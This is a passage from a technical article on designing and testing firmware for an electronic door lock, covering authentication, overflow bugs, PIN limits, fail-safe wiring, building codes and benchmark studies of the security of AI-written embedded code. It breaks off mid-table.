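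A password doesn't provide freshness, because a recorded message contains the right password. Encrypting the message doesn't help either if the same command always produces the same encrypted bytes, since an attacker can resend those bytes without understanding them. The usual solution is for the controller to send out a new random number, called a challenge, before each command. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or tag, from the challenge and the command together:

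tag = HMAC(key, challenge + command)

The sender uses a secret key and HMAC, a standard function, to compute a tag from the controller's challenge and the command. Nobody can feasibly predict the tag without the key. The controller does the same calculation and checks that the tags match. An old tag fails because the controller issues a new challenge each time. The tag also has to cover how long the lock stays open, or an attacker could intercept a command to open it for five seconds and change the duration.

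With these checks, the function becomes:

```cpp
void onMessage(const uint8_t* data, size_t length) {
  if (length != COMMAND_LENGTH || blocked()) return;  // length, attempts
  bool valid = tagMatches(data, challenge);           // sender, freshness
  replaceChallenge();                                 // each one works once
  if (!valid) { countFailure(); return; }
  long seconds;
  if (!readWholeNumber(data, seconds)) return;        // type
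  if (seconds < 1 || seconds > 30) return;            // range
  openFor(seconds * 1000UL);
}
```

The length check comes first because every later line reads from fixed positions in the message.

### An opening time of −1 second

In the original function, a command with an opening time of −1 would leave the door unlocked for more than seven weeks. Somebody could send that value by accident, since programmers often use −1 to mean "not set".

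The program multiplies −1 by 1,000 and stores the result in `openMs`, which on these boards is an unsigned 32-bit number and can hold only values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A negative number wraps around to the top of that range, so −1,000 becomes 4,294,967,296 − 1,000 = 4,294,966,296 milliseconds, or about 49.7 days. The relay stays on, the magnet has no current, and the controller otherwise works normally.

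On some boards, a reasonable request can cause the same fault. The Arduino Uno R3 stores an ordinary `int` in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. If the program kept the seconds in an `int`, an opening time of 32 seconds would work. At 33 seconds, the multiplication would overflow, typically to −32,536, and the door would again stay open for about 49.7 days. Someone who tested the lock with 5, 10 and 30 seconds would not find the fault.

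The program has to check the range before it converts the number to an unsigned one. An unsigned number can't be negative, so testing for negative values after the conversion is useless.

### Guessing the PIN

At one attempt per second, someone could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in just under 2 hours and 47 minutes. On average, they would find the right one in half that time.

With the block in requirement 4, trying all 10,000 takes 2,000 groups of five with 1,999 five-minute blocks between them:

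10,000 × 1 s + 1,999 × 300 s = 609,700 s ≈ 7.1 days

The blocks account for nearly all of that time, so typing faster saves almost none of it. A device that entered 30 codes a second would still need about 6.9 days.

Trying every code would take a week, but an intruder could find the right one sooner. In a 12-hour night, they could try about 710 codes, for a 7% chance of getting in. Over a 60-hour weekend, the chance would be about 35%. A six-digit PIN is an easy improvement, since trying every code with the same block would take almost two years. The controller could also make each block longer than the last or alert somebody after the second one.

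Blocking also lets anyone who can reach the keypad keep the staff out for five minutes by typing five wrong codes. That is a nuisance at an office and might be unacceptable in a hospital ward.

The limit on wrong PINs also has to cover every way of submitting one. If a phone app can send PINs over the network but the program counts only wrong entries from the keypad, an intruder can keep guessing over the network without being blocked.

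### A commercial lock with several of these gaps

Sciener makes hardware and software for electronic locks sold under many brand names. *Say Friend and Enter* (Aronsky, Strovinsky and Telem, 2024) examines one of these locks, the Kontrol Lux, which owners control from a phone over Bluetooth. The paper doesn't attribute any of the lock's firmware to AI, so the case shows mistakes people can make.

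After about five wrong PINs, the lock sounded an alarm and refused input for about 15 seconds, and the researchers found no way around this. The delay adds almost a year to trying every seven-digit PIN one at a time. But the lock did not limit wrong answers to the challenge that a phone had to answer, and the challenge had only 65,536 possible values. By combining this with other flaws, the researchers could open the lock in 40 minutes or less.

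Owners could also give guests a digital key that was valid only for certain dates. Only the phone app enforced the dates, so a guest who extracted the key's data from the app could keep using it until somebody reset the lock. The lock itself has to check the dates, because whoever holds the phone can alter what the app does.

The researchers discovered another flaw by accident when they forgot to encrypt one of their test program's messages and the lock accepted it anyway. They noticed only days later. The lock's encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the firmware first calculated how many full blocks a message contained. For a message shorter than 16 bytes, the answer was zero, so the firmware skipped decryption and processed the message as if it had been decrypted. Aleph Research's *The Kontrol Lux lock can be forced to process arbitrary unencrypted messages* (2024) rates the flaw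 as high severity. Rejecting any message of the wrong length would have prevented it.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Sceiner firmware locks and associated devices are vulnerable to encryption downgrade* (2024) adds that some of the locks install firmware updates sent over Bluetooth without checking where they came from. It lists no software fix. Owners can prevent several of the attacks by turning off Bluetooth functions, but this may not be practical because the locks are designed for use with the app. CERT had received no statement from Sciener when it published the note, more than four months after Aleph Research reported the flaws.

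### How often models leave the checks out

The measurement closest to lock firmware is Chen, Shuai and colleagues' *HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 924 tasks, of which 325 involve firmware in C and the rest involve chip designs. Each task has a list of requirements for what the code should do, which the model sees, and a list of protections the code should have, which it doesn't see. The researchers then test the model's code separately for each requirement on both lists.

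On a first attempt, the 18 models met between 74% and 94% of the functional requirements but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements. For firmware in C, the security figure was 38%. Up to five rounds of feedback on functional faults then raised the models' security scores by about 4 to 12 percentage points, but none reached 50%. Someone who keeps asking a model to fix a lock's code until the lock works will probably still have code with missing checks.

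One of the paper's examples is much like the PIN limit problem. A model wrote a settings register that was supposed to lock after the first write. The normal route enforced the lock and passed its tests, but a second route into the same register didn't check the lock.

The benchmark has weaknesses. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the tasks and the tests, and experts audited only 100 of them. When Chen and colleagues deliberately inserted faults, the tests caught 70% on average, so some insecure code probably passed. On the other hand, a competent engineer might not have guessed some of the hidden requirements. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest security score on a first attempt, and having written the tasks and tests may have helped it.

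Code that reads incoming messages seems to be a particular problem. According to a University of Waterloo seminar notice, developers may well give this job to a model because network standards are public and easy to paste into a prompt. Dunne's doctoral thesis from the same university, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* (2026), examined model-written C for networking in embedded devices. The faults included buffer and integer overflows, and the models did poorly on tasks that handle memory directly. Dunne argues that existing C benchmarks understate the difficulty because their tasks aren't realistic enough, and offers a new set, EmbedEvalC.

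Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) found in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* that missing input checks were among the most common faults across 5,000 general C tasks. A typical program read a number from the user but never checked whether it had received one. The researchers fed warnings from analysis tools back to the models, and for one model, CodeLlama 7B, the share of tasks with security defects fell from 49% to 19%. Missing input checks were still the most common recognised flaw afterwards. The models were small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

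### Attempt limits in the IOActive study

For *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study by the security consultancy IOActive, Flood sent 730 ordinary programming requests, none of which mentioned security, to 27 configurations of models and coding tools. Automated detectors found no limit on attempts or requests in 98.8% of 81 tests, and insecure authentication in 96.3% of 108 tests.

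Those totals appear to come from only three and four requests, each repeated across the 27 configurations, so 80 of the 81 answers to three requests had no limit. The study mostly covers web and cloud software, and only 11 of the 730 requests were for C. The result is still believable for a keypad, because nothing in a request such as "a keypad lock that opens for five seconds" suggests a limit.

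Flood also ran 20 models five times each on the same requests, with a setting that increases random variation. In 13.8% of the tests, the code had full protection in one run and none in another. So two people who ask the same model for the same lock could get one program with a PIN limit and one without. If someone asks for the whole program again after a small change, the version they install may lack a check that was in the version they reviewed.

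Other parts of the study are less reliable. The detectors analyze the code without running it, and the score doesn't measure whether the program works. Using software instead of human reviewers makes the scoring consistent, but a detector that misses a protection will miss it every time. The paper gives the average security score as 58.9%, 59.8% and 58.1% in different places. It also describes memory safety as 100% secure, yet reports buffer overflows in 61.1% of the relevant tests.

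The ranking is also odd because StarCoder2, a small and much older model, scores 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6. This may be because weaker models write shorter programs, which give the detectors less to flag. But Chen and colleagues, who did run the code, also found no significant link between coding ability and security when the request didn't mention security. Newer models may therefore have had little advantage on this kind of request, although I wouldn't choose StarCoder2 to program a lock based on a three-point difference.

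The tool the model ran in made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, and 83.8% when the app also had security instructions.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a similar average using a different method. The models it tested produced code without a known vulnerability in 56% of tests, compared with 55% in its first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits from bad results. Its tasks aren't lock firmware either, and results varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, but only 12% of those for log injection, in which an attacker enters text that forges log entries. That fault could affect the example door if the controller copied a name from a network command into its log without removing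 line breaks.

### Asking for secure code

If a model leaves out checks because nobody mentioned them, an obvious remedy is to mention them. Flood tried this with nine models, and these are some of the average security scores, in percent:

| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Examples of secure and insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
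| GPT-4 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.3 | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (7B) | 57.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder (33B) | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

Adding "write secure code" to the request raised the scores of the two Claude models and lowered those of the other seven. Flood also asked the models to review and fix their own output, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its best score, 61.9%, but helped the OpenAI models less than the examples did. Many of these differences are small. When Flood repeated the same requests on a different set of tests, a typical model's best and worst scores were six or seven points apart.

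Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from prompting for security. A general reminder noticeably improved the code from several of the commercial models, and naming the type of vulnerability improved it more. Neither had much effect on smaller open models. The stronger models can evidently add many of these protections but don't do so unprompted.

A request for lock code can be more specific than the requests in either study. For example, "Block all PIN entry for five minutes after five wrong codes, whether they come from the keypad or the network" gives the model a rule to implement that the owner can test. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps with lock code, but the model at least doesn't have to guess the rule.

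### What a 92.4% repair rate leaves out

Another approach is to have software find the faults and the model repair them. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write firmware to read sensors and handle network messages. The firmware ran on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for devices, inside the QEMU emulator. The researchers fuzzed it, meaning they sent it random and malformed input, and used static analysis tools to look for suspicious code without running it. They gave the error reports to GPT-4, which wrote a patch, and then tested the firmware again.

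This loop fixed 67.3% of the flaws with GPT-4 alone and 92.4% with three additional AI agents for detecting threats, improving performance and checking compliance. One round of repair was usually enough, though some faults needed a person's help.

The rate is the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified, so it leaves out any flaw the tests missed. If a program had 100 flaws and the tests found 40, fixing 37 would give a rate of 92.5% and leave 63 in the firmware. Abtahi and Azim report no counts, so 92.4% could mean 61 flaws out of 66 or 610 out of 660. The agents may also have changed how many flaws the system found, in which case the two percentages have different denominators.

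The tests could find a fairly limited range of flaws. The paper mentions sophisticated fuzzers, but according to its results section, the current version injects input and searches the log for error text, such as "overflow" or a missed deadline. A command to open the example door for −1 second would cause neither. The firmware would keep meeting its deadlines for 49.7 days with the door unlocked, and the flaw would never enter the calculation. The emulator also had no real relay or other hardware attached.

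The experiment supports the idea that models are better at repairing faults than at avoiding them. Dolcetti and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models were very poor at detecting faults in code but fixed many when given a failed test or a description of the vulnerability. Producing the failed test is the difficult part.

### Finding a missing check

A boundary test tries values at and just beyond the limits of what the program should accept. For an opening time of 1 to 30 seconds, the tester tries 0, 1, 30 and 31, along with −1, an empty field, letters and a very large number. To check message length, they send one message that is a byte too short and another that is a byte too long. To check freshness, they send the same valid command twice, and only the first should open the door. To check the PIN limit, they enter five wrong codes and then the right one, which should fail until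 five minutes have passed.

This approach can work well despite its simplicity. *Systematically Detecting Packet Validation Vulnerabilities in Embedded Network Stacks* (2023) describes tests on four human-written programs that handle network traffic in small devices. The researchers systematically changed up to three fields in each message. They reproduced 12 of 14 known vulnerabilities and found seven new defects, including some in programs that others had already fuzzed. They recommend this kind of testing before fuzzing.

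Fuzzing is useful for trying combinations that nobody thought of, such as a short message with an unusual last byte. But *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like many fuzzing techniques, mainly exposes crashes and exceptions. A fuzzer might well send the example door an opening time of −1 but move on to the next input because nothing had crashed. To catch the fault, the tester has to add a rule such as "the relay must never stay on for more than 30 seconds" and have the test system measure the relay.

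A finished lock is harder to fuzz because the tester can't see what its program is doing. Dunne suggests measuring the device's power consumption to tell when an input has caused a new response. The method consistently detected responses involving five or more instructions that access memory.

Static analysis can follow a value from the network message to the place where the program uses it, and flag a copy with no length check. It can also catch the opening-time fault. The GCC compiler's `-Wsign-conversion` option, which is off by default for C++, warns about conversions from signed to unsigned numbers. But the programmer could silence that warning by making the conversion explicit, and the door would still stay open for 49.7 days.

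None of these methods can infer a rule that nobody has written down. Leaving a door open for ten minutes is normal at a loading bay but a serious breach at a drug storeroom, yet the code could be identical. A tool also cannot infer that a guest's key should stop working on Sunday, or that five wrong PINs are too many. Somebody who knows the building has to set these rules, preferably before asking the model for the code.

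## Unsafe states at start-up, power loss and lost contact

Somebody also has to decide what the door does when the controller has no valid command, such as at start-up, after a reset or when the network is down. The state an output takes at these times is its default state. Engineers often ask for a device that "fails safely", but for a door this is meaningless until somebody decides which danger matters more, a stranger getting in or somebody inside being unable to get out.

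Whether a lock should release on a fault can depend on the door. *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), an advice note from Northern Ireland's fire service (NIFRS), generally recommends that electronic locks on escape routes in hospitals and care homes release on any relevant fault, including one in the fire alarm system. But on some wards this would be dangerous, because a technician who removed a fire detector from its base could unlock the doors, and a resident with dementia could walk out unsupervised. On units with violent patients, NIFRS considers release on every fault unlikely to be acceptable. If a request for code specifies only that the lock should fail safely, the model can't determine which kind of door it is for.

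### What the wiring does in each failure

The program can't carry out any rule once it has stopped. The door's state then depends on the type of lock and on which relay contact carries the lock's current. This table gives the state from outside:

| Lock | Relay contact | Lock's supply fails | Controller loses power | Wire to the lock breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Normally closed | Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked |
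| Fail-safe | Normally open | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Fail-secure | Normally open | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Fail-secure | Normally closed | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |

A fail-safe lock on the normally open contact unlocks in all three failures. This lets people leave, but it also lets anyone in whenever the controller restarts. A fail-secure lock on the same contact stays locked in all three, so it suits an exit only if a lever or push bar retracts the latch mechanically.

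Unlike a power loss, a program freeze usually leaves the pin that drives the relay at its last level, so the relay stays where it was. If the example door's program froze during the five seconds after a valid code, the door would stay unlocked until somebody restarted the controller.

If damaged wires short-circuit and bypass the relay in the example door, the magnet stays powered and no command can release it. Welded relay contacts have the same effect.

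### An exit button that depends on the program

When the controller of the example door (the table's first row) loses power, the magnet still holds the door shut. If the designer had connected the exit button only to the microcontroller, like another key on the keypad, the program would have to read the button and energise the relay to release the door. With the program stopped, pressing the button would do nothing, and the people inside would be trapped.

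A broken wire to that button could trap them too. Such a button usually closes a contact when pressed, so a broken wire gives the program the same input as an unpressed button. The fault could go unnoticed until somebody needed to leave.

The example door avoids both problems because the magnet's current runs through a contact in the button. Pressing the button opens that contact and cuts the current, whatever state the relay is in. If the wire breaks, the door unlocks, and somebody will probably notice.

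Where US codes require such a button, the code text in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022) also requires the door to stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds after someone presses it. A plain push button restores the current as soon as the person lets go, so it needs its own timer. If the controller's program timed the 30 seconds instead, the exit would depend on software again.

### What current codes require

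The International Building Code (IBC) is a model code that US states and cities adopt, often with changes. iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) explains the 2024 edition's rules for each type of electric lock. Two sections commonly apply to magnetic locks:

| Arrangement | What must release the lock |
|---|---|
| Sensor release | A sensor that detects somebody approaching; loss of power to the sensor, lock or locking system; a manual button; the fire alarm or sprinklers, if the building has them |
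| Door hardware release | A switch in the handle, push bar or sensor bar on the door; loss of power to the locking system |

After a fire alarm, a sensor-released lock must stay unlocked until somebody resets the alarm system. The code section on locks released by door hardware doesn't require a connection to the alarm. According to iDigHardware's *What's next 2024 IBC changes electrified hardware* (2022), the 2024 International Building Code no longer allows sensor-released magnetic locks on doors that must have panic hardware, such as a push bar.

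The example door has an exit button but no sensor and no switch in its handle, so it would not satisfy either section. Its designer would have to add a sensor or a switch, however good the program was.

Local rules can differ. New York City's *Delayed egress locking systems*, part of the city's building code, has similar rules for sensor-released locks, including the direct cut in power and the 30 seconds, but allows these locks only in certain types of building. ICC's web page *2027 International Building Code* gave mid-October 2026 as the next edition's release date, but a new edition doesn't apply in a jurisdiction until that jurisdiction adopts it.

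In US workplaces, Section 1910.36 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also bans any device on an exit route door that could restrict emergency use of the route if the device failed. The rule doesn't mention software, but an exit button that works only while a program is running seems to be such a device.

In England, volume 2 of *Approved Document B* (2019) is the relevant guidance for buildings other than dwellings. Under its paragraph 5.11, as quoted in the fire service forum thread *Building Regs*, electrically powered locks should unlock when the fire alarm operates, when power fails or there is a system error, and when somebody uses the manual release. The person who started the thread asked whether a lock must meet all three conditions or just one. The sensible reading is all three, because a lock that responded only to the fire alarm could trap people after a system error.

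The British standard BS 7273-4 covers the connection between a fire alarm and a door's release mechanism. The UK's Fire Industry Association lists the faults that must release the door in each of the standard's three categories (FIA, 2025). "Critical" actuation covers faults such as a break or short circuit in the signal wiring, a relevant fault at the alarm panel, and a disabled detector that the door depends on. "Standard" actuation covers faults in the signal path and a low supply voltage, but not every fault at the panel. NIFRS recommends critical actuation for schools, hospitals and premises open to the public, with standard actuation as a possible alternative on wards like those described above.

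NIFRS accepts "indirect" actuation for locks in ordinary offices with trained staff. In this arrangement, the alarm signal can pass through the access controller, and the required protection against wiring faults extends only as far as that controller. If the controller's program has frozen, it may never act on the alarm. The example door avoids this problem because its fire alarm cuts power to the magnet directly.

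These rules leave some doubt about whether the example door's magnet may stay on when only the microcontroller loses power. A US official might count the microcontroller as part of the "locking system", and an English one might call its failure a "system error". Moving the magnet to the relay's normally open contact would release the door when the microcontroller lost power, but the door would then also unlock during every restart, which breaks requirement 6. The designer should settle this with the local authority before anyone writes the code.

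### Before the program has control

Many cheap relay boards switch on when their control pin is low (near zero volts) and off when it is high. If a model assumes the opposite, the example door stays unlocked all day and locks for five seconds after a valid code. Anyone who tries the door will notice that. A brief opening at each start is easier to miss:

```cpp
void setup() {
  pinMode(RELAY, OUTPUT);       // pin usually goes low: door unlocks
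  connectToNetwork();           // may take ten seconds
  digitalWrite(RELAY, HIGH);    // relay off: door locks
}
```

The first line turns the pin into an output, which usually starts low. The relay therefore switches on and cuts the magnet's current until the network connection is ready. If `connectToNetwork` waits until the network is back up, the door stays unlocked throughout an outage, which breaks requirement 7.

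The program should set the relay to "off" immediately after the first line. The pin may still go low for a few microseconds, but that is too short to move a mechanical relay, which takes several milliseconds. Connecting to the network should have a time limit or run in the background. Otherwise, if the network is down, the door would be locked and the keypad would not work until the network returned.

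Code cannot control the relay pin before the program starts. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) measured the delay before the program starts on several emulated chips. It was 4 microseconds on the type of chip in the Arduino Uno R3 but 402 to 502 milliseconds on the ESP32-S3. During a reset, the relay pin is often an input that nothing drives, and on some chips certain pins briefly change level. Half a second without current is long enough for somebody pulling on the handle to open the door. A resistor can hold the pin at the level that keeps the relay off, provided the designer chooses a pin whose level the chip does not change during start-up.

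EmbedGym tests model-written firmware on simulated boards. Zhao and colleagues gave eight models 598 tasks and also checked a sample of the tasks, including a keypad lock, on physical boards. When the models could compile their code but not run it, 99.7% of the programs compiled, and 19.9% of those failed when the researchers ran them. Letting the models press simulated buttons, change sensor values and inspect the pins raised the overall pass rate to 89.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, reached 98.2%.

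In 309 cases, simulator feedback led a model to fix a program that had failed without it. A third of these programs had reversed pin or threshold logic that stayed hidden while the inputs were idle. However, EmbedGym starts its test clock when the programmer's own code begins, so its tests would miss a relay that opened the door in the half second before that.

### A delay that blocks the exit

A model might implement the block after five wrong codes like this:

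```cpp
if (wrongCodes >= 5) delay(300000);   // wait five minutes
```

The feature appears to work because the keypad stops accepting codes, but `delay` also blocks the main loop, as the 20-second pause in the keypad tutorial does. If the exit button depended on that loop, someone outside could trap the people inside for five minutes by typing five wrong codes. The program should instead record when the lockout began and check the elapsed time on each pass through the loop.

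Models also have trouble with buttons. A button's contacts usually bounce for a few milliseconds when pressed, so the program may count one press as several. In *EmbedAgent* (2025), a benchmark of embedded programming, poor handling of this bounce caused 43 of 108 push-button errors in one set of tasks and 51 of 106 in another. If each press switched a lock between open and closed, a bounce could immediately relock the door. A direct exit switch with its own 30-second timer doesn't depend on the program's count.

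### An old command after reconnection

Many connected devices use MQTT, a protocol in which a central server called a broker passes messages between them. A sender can mark a message as "retained", which tells the broker to store it for devices that connect later. This is useful for a thermostat's target temperature but dangerous for a command to open a door:

1. On Monday, the owner's phone sends a retained "open" message, and the door opens for five seconds.
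2. On Tuesday night, the building's Wi-Fi fails and comes back.
3. The controller reconnects to the broker and asks for its messages.
4. The broker delivers Monday's message, and the door opens again.

The random challenge described earlier prevents this unless it comes from a standard random function that repeats its sequence after each start, as happens on some boards. The first challenge is then the same every time, and an intruder who recorded the command that answered it could resend that command after the next reset. The controller should use a hardware random number generator or another source that changes between starts.

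### A counter that returns to zero

Arduino programs commonly measure time with `millis()`, which counts the milliseconds since the program started. The count is an unsigned 32-bit number, like `openMs` in the earlier example, so it returns to zero after about 49.7 days (49 days, 17 hours and 2 minutes). A program that compares times directly can unlock the door at that moment:

```cpp
void openForFiveSeconds() {
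  openUntil = millis() + 5000;
}

void loop() {
  digitalWrite(RELAY, millis() < openUntil ? RELAY_ON : RELAY_OFF);
  readKeypad();
}
```

Suppose the controller starts at 9:00 on a Monday. On the Monday seven weeks later, somebody enters the day's last code at 18:00. The counter is at 4,266,000,000, so the program sets `openUntil` to 4,266,005,000, and the door locks five seconds later as it should. At 02:02 on Tuesday, the counter returns to zero. Zero is less than 4,266,005,000, so the relay switches on and the door unlocks.

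The door stays unlocked until somebody enters a valid code in the morning. The program then sets a new locking time five seconds ahead, after which the door locks and the fault disappears. If the program writes to its log only when it receives a valid request, it has no record that the door was unlocked all night.

The usual remedy is to subtract the starting time from the current time. Unsigned subtraction gives the right answer even when the counter has wrapped. If the door opens when the counter is at 4,294,966,296 and the counter now reads 4,000, the result is 5,000 milliseconds:

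```cpp
bool released = false;
unsigned long releasedAt = 0;

void openForFiveSeconds() {
  released = true;
  releasedAt = millis();
}

void loop() {
  if (released && millis() - releasedAt >= 5000) released = false;
  digitalWrite(RELAY, released ? RELAY_ON : RELAY_OFF);
  readKeypad();
}
```

Without the `released` variable, a program that kept the relay on whenever `millis() - releasedAt` was below 5,000 would open the door for the first five seconds after every reset, because both numbers start at zero.

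A test that lasts a few minutes won't find the wraparound fault unless the tester starts the counter near its maximum. Regular restarts hide the fault too, so a lock that loses power every month might never show it.

### What a watchdog can and cannot repair

A watchdog is a timer that resets the processor unless the program restarts the timer regularly, typically every few seconds. If the network code hangs while the example door is unlocked, the watchdog resets the controller, and the relay returns to its default state. If the start-up code and wiring are sound, the door then locks again automatically.

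A watchdog can't correct a program that runs normally but gives the wrong output. During the unlocked night in the previous example, the main loop would have kept restarting the watchdog timer. A reset also can't separate welded contacts or repair a broken wire. If a fault recurs each time the program starts, the controller will keep resetting, and the relay pin may be undefined for half a second during each reset.

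The program also has to restart the watchdog from the right place. If a separate timer routine restarts the watchdog, the main loop can hang without causing a reset. On an ESP32, a long `delay` lets background tasks continue, so a watchdog that monitors only those tasks won't end the five-minute wait described above.

A reset can weaken the PIN limit because it erases ordinary variables, including the count of wrong codes. Suppose an intruder can send a malformed message after every fifth attempt to crash the controller, which takes five seconds to restart. At one code per second, trying all 10,000 PINs would take about five and a half hours instead of a week. The program should therefore store the count and any active block in memory that survives a reset.

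A lock's code should not save the relay's state and restore it after a power cut. Some smart-home devices do this, which is convenient for a lamp, but a lock could open by itself when the power returned if the power had failed while someone was coming in.

### Closed-loop tests of model-written controllers

Models can write code that handles many of these failures when the request describes the right response. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five simulated machines. The models wrote ESP32 firmware from a plain-text description, and the firmware ran in an emulator. Its commands changed the state of the simulated machine, and the machine's sensor readings went back to the firmware.

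The study compared seven models under four conditions, with three runs per task, totalling 420 runs. In the main condition, a model could build and test its code but received no feedback from the researchers' hidden tests. Another condition allowed one attempt without the testing tools. The other two gave feedback after each submission, one as a pass/fail result and the other in detail.

García-Carrasco and colleagues report results by task, not by individual requirement. These are the passes out of three in the main condition for the three strongest models:

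| Machine | Example of required behaviour | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Stop the pump if data is more than a second old | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heated chamber | Switch the heater off early if the temperature is rising near the limit | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Pressure vessel | Keep the vent open until both the pressure and door signals are valid | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Mixing tank | Keep the heater off when the level is low | 3 | 0 | 1 |
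| Filter tank | Restart the sequence after a disturbance | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pressure vessel task is the most similar to controlling a door. Its two inputs can go stale independently, opening the vessel's door overrides everything else, and the program must never run the compressor with the vent open. The filter tank was the hardest task, probably because the program had to track its progress and recover when conditions changed.

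GPT-5.4 passed 14 of its 15 runs in the main condition, Qwen3.5 27B passed nine and GPT-5.4 mini passed eight. The four other Qwen models passed between zero and four. The gap between nine and eight is too small to show that one model is better. By the paper's own calculation, 15 runs per model in each condition are enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 percentage points or more.

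Most of the smaller models' programs for the pressure vessel failed the hidden unit tests, which run before the simulation. GPT-5.4 mini's programs for the mixing tank reached the simulation but failed there. The paper doesn't separate timeout faults from interlock faults, but it warns that a model's own tests can check the obvious thresholds and miss the response to a timeout.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness, including in newer models. In 501 cases, a model's firmware failed even though the model had access to the simulator. In 43.1% of these cases, the model missed a fault visible in its own test output, and in 34.9%, it had tested only normal inputs.

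The closed-loop results are encouraging but incomplete evidence for doors. The descriptions specified the safe state, such as pump off or vent open, so a pass shows only that a model can implement a default it is given. The firmware also sent its commands as text instead of switching pins, so a reversed relay or an undefined pin could not cause a failure. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave start-up effects, watchdogs and recovery after a restart for future work.

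### Judging whether the hardware is safe

A correct program can still run on an unsafe circuit. For example, if the relay draws too much current from the board's supply, the voltage may drop and reset the controller each time it tries to open the door. Someone building a lock might well ask a model whether a particular connection is safe.

Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ElecSafety*, tested models on questions that each named a microcontroller board and a proposed action. The model had to answer "safe", "hazardous" or "cannot determine". The right answer often depended on the exact board. A 9-volt supply on the VIN pin, for example, is within the limits of an Arduino Due but exceeds the 5.5-volt maximum of an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010.

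Given only the board's name and the question, the six models averaged 40.8% accuracy. Adding the manufacturer's rules for that board raised this to 51.5%. Limiting answers to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) raised the averages to 45.4% without the rules and 55.8% with them. Without the rules, the models did worse on average than if they had answered "hazardous" every time, which would have scored 48%. Gemma 3 12B had the best single result, 69.5%, with the rules and the length limit.

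All six were small open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the percentages are poor evidence about the best current models. The explanations were weaker than the labels. Claude Opus 5, another AI model, graded a sample of 216 responses and found that only 29 applied the manufacturer's limits correctly by every criterion. The most common mistake was citing the wrong limit. Even the best configuration was unreliable when a value was close to a limit or the question left out a necessary fact. Someone who asks a model whether a relay board will work with an ESP32 should therefore check the voltage and current in both datasheets, even if the answer sounds right.

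## Relay logic that compiles and still fails

The closed-loop tests of ESP32 firmware involved only five machines. Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover hundreds of tasks for industrial controllers (PLCs). In both, many model-written programs compiled but did the wrong thing.

Neither benchmark includes a door lock. PLCWorld's tasks involve equipment such as conveyors, grippers and lifts, and CycleBench consists mostly of small control programs, such as one for a motion-activated light. Newer models have also come out since the tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model in EmbedGym, appears in neither benchmark, so the success rates may understate what current models can do. A reviewer can still look for the same faults in a lock program.

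### PLCWorld's simulated equipment

PLCWorld also tests programs in a closed loop, with a simulated plant made up of the equipment and the workpieces it handles. The plant responds to the program's outputs after every scan and supplies the next sensor readings.

In one easy task, the program must pick up a product with a gripper. The PLC scans every 10 milliseconds and the gripper needs 100 to 200 milliseconds to close, so 10 to 20 scans pass between the command and the grip. The program must report completion by scan 1,550 and keep holding the product until scan 1,600.

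Kim and colleagues wrote 100 tasks, half about moving equipment into position and half about moving workpieces. The models write their programs in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal. Each program then runs under several conditions, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs. The conditions vary the starting positions, response times or incoming requests within limits given in the task description, so a program with a fixed wait could pass with a fast gripper and fail with a slow one.

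The level of difficulty depends on how much the program has to coordinate:

| Level | What the program coordinates | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One function, such as closing a gripper | 83.96% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 84.09% |
| Hard | Independent jobs that share equipment or space | 24.51% |

GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each program, without tools or feedback, and repeated the whole set three times. It scored 62.65% overall, close to Gemini 3.8 Flash at 61.17%, while GPT-4o scored 2.18%.

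An entrance with two doors and a vestibule is a small version of a hard task, because people at either door make independent requests for the same space. But the hard tasks have between 37 and 146 input and output signals, and two doors need perhaps ten, so a success rate of 24.51% is probably too pessimistic for a two-door entrance.

### Why success and safety have separate scores

PLCWorld scores task success and safety violations separately, because a machine can finish its job dangerously, or fail without causing harm if it just stands still. A violation might be two conflicting commands, a movement that an interlock should have blocked, or a collision.

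These are GPT-5.5's results for the 1,393 cases in which its program passed an initial check:

| | No violation observed | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
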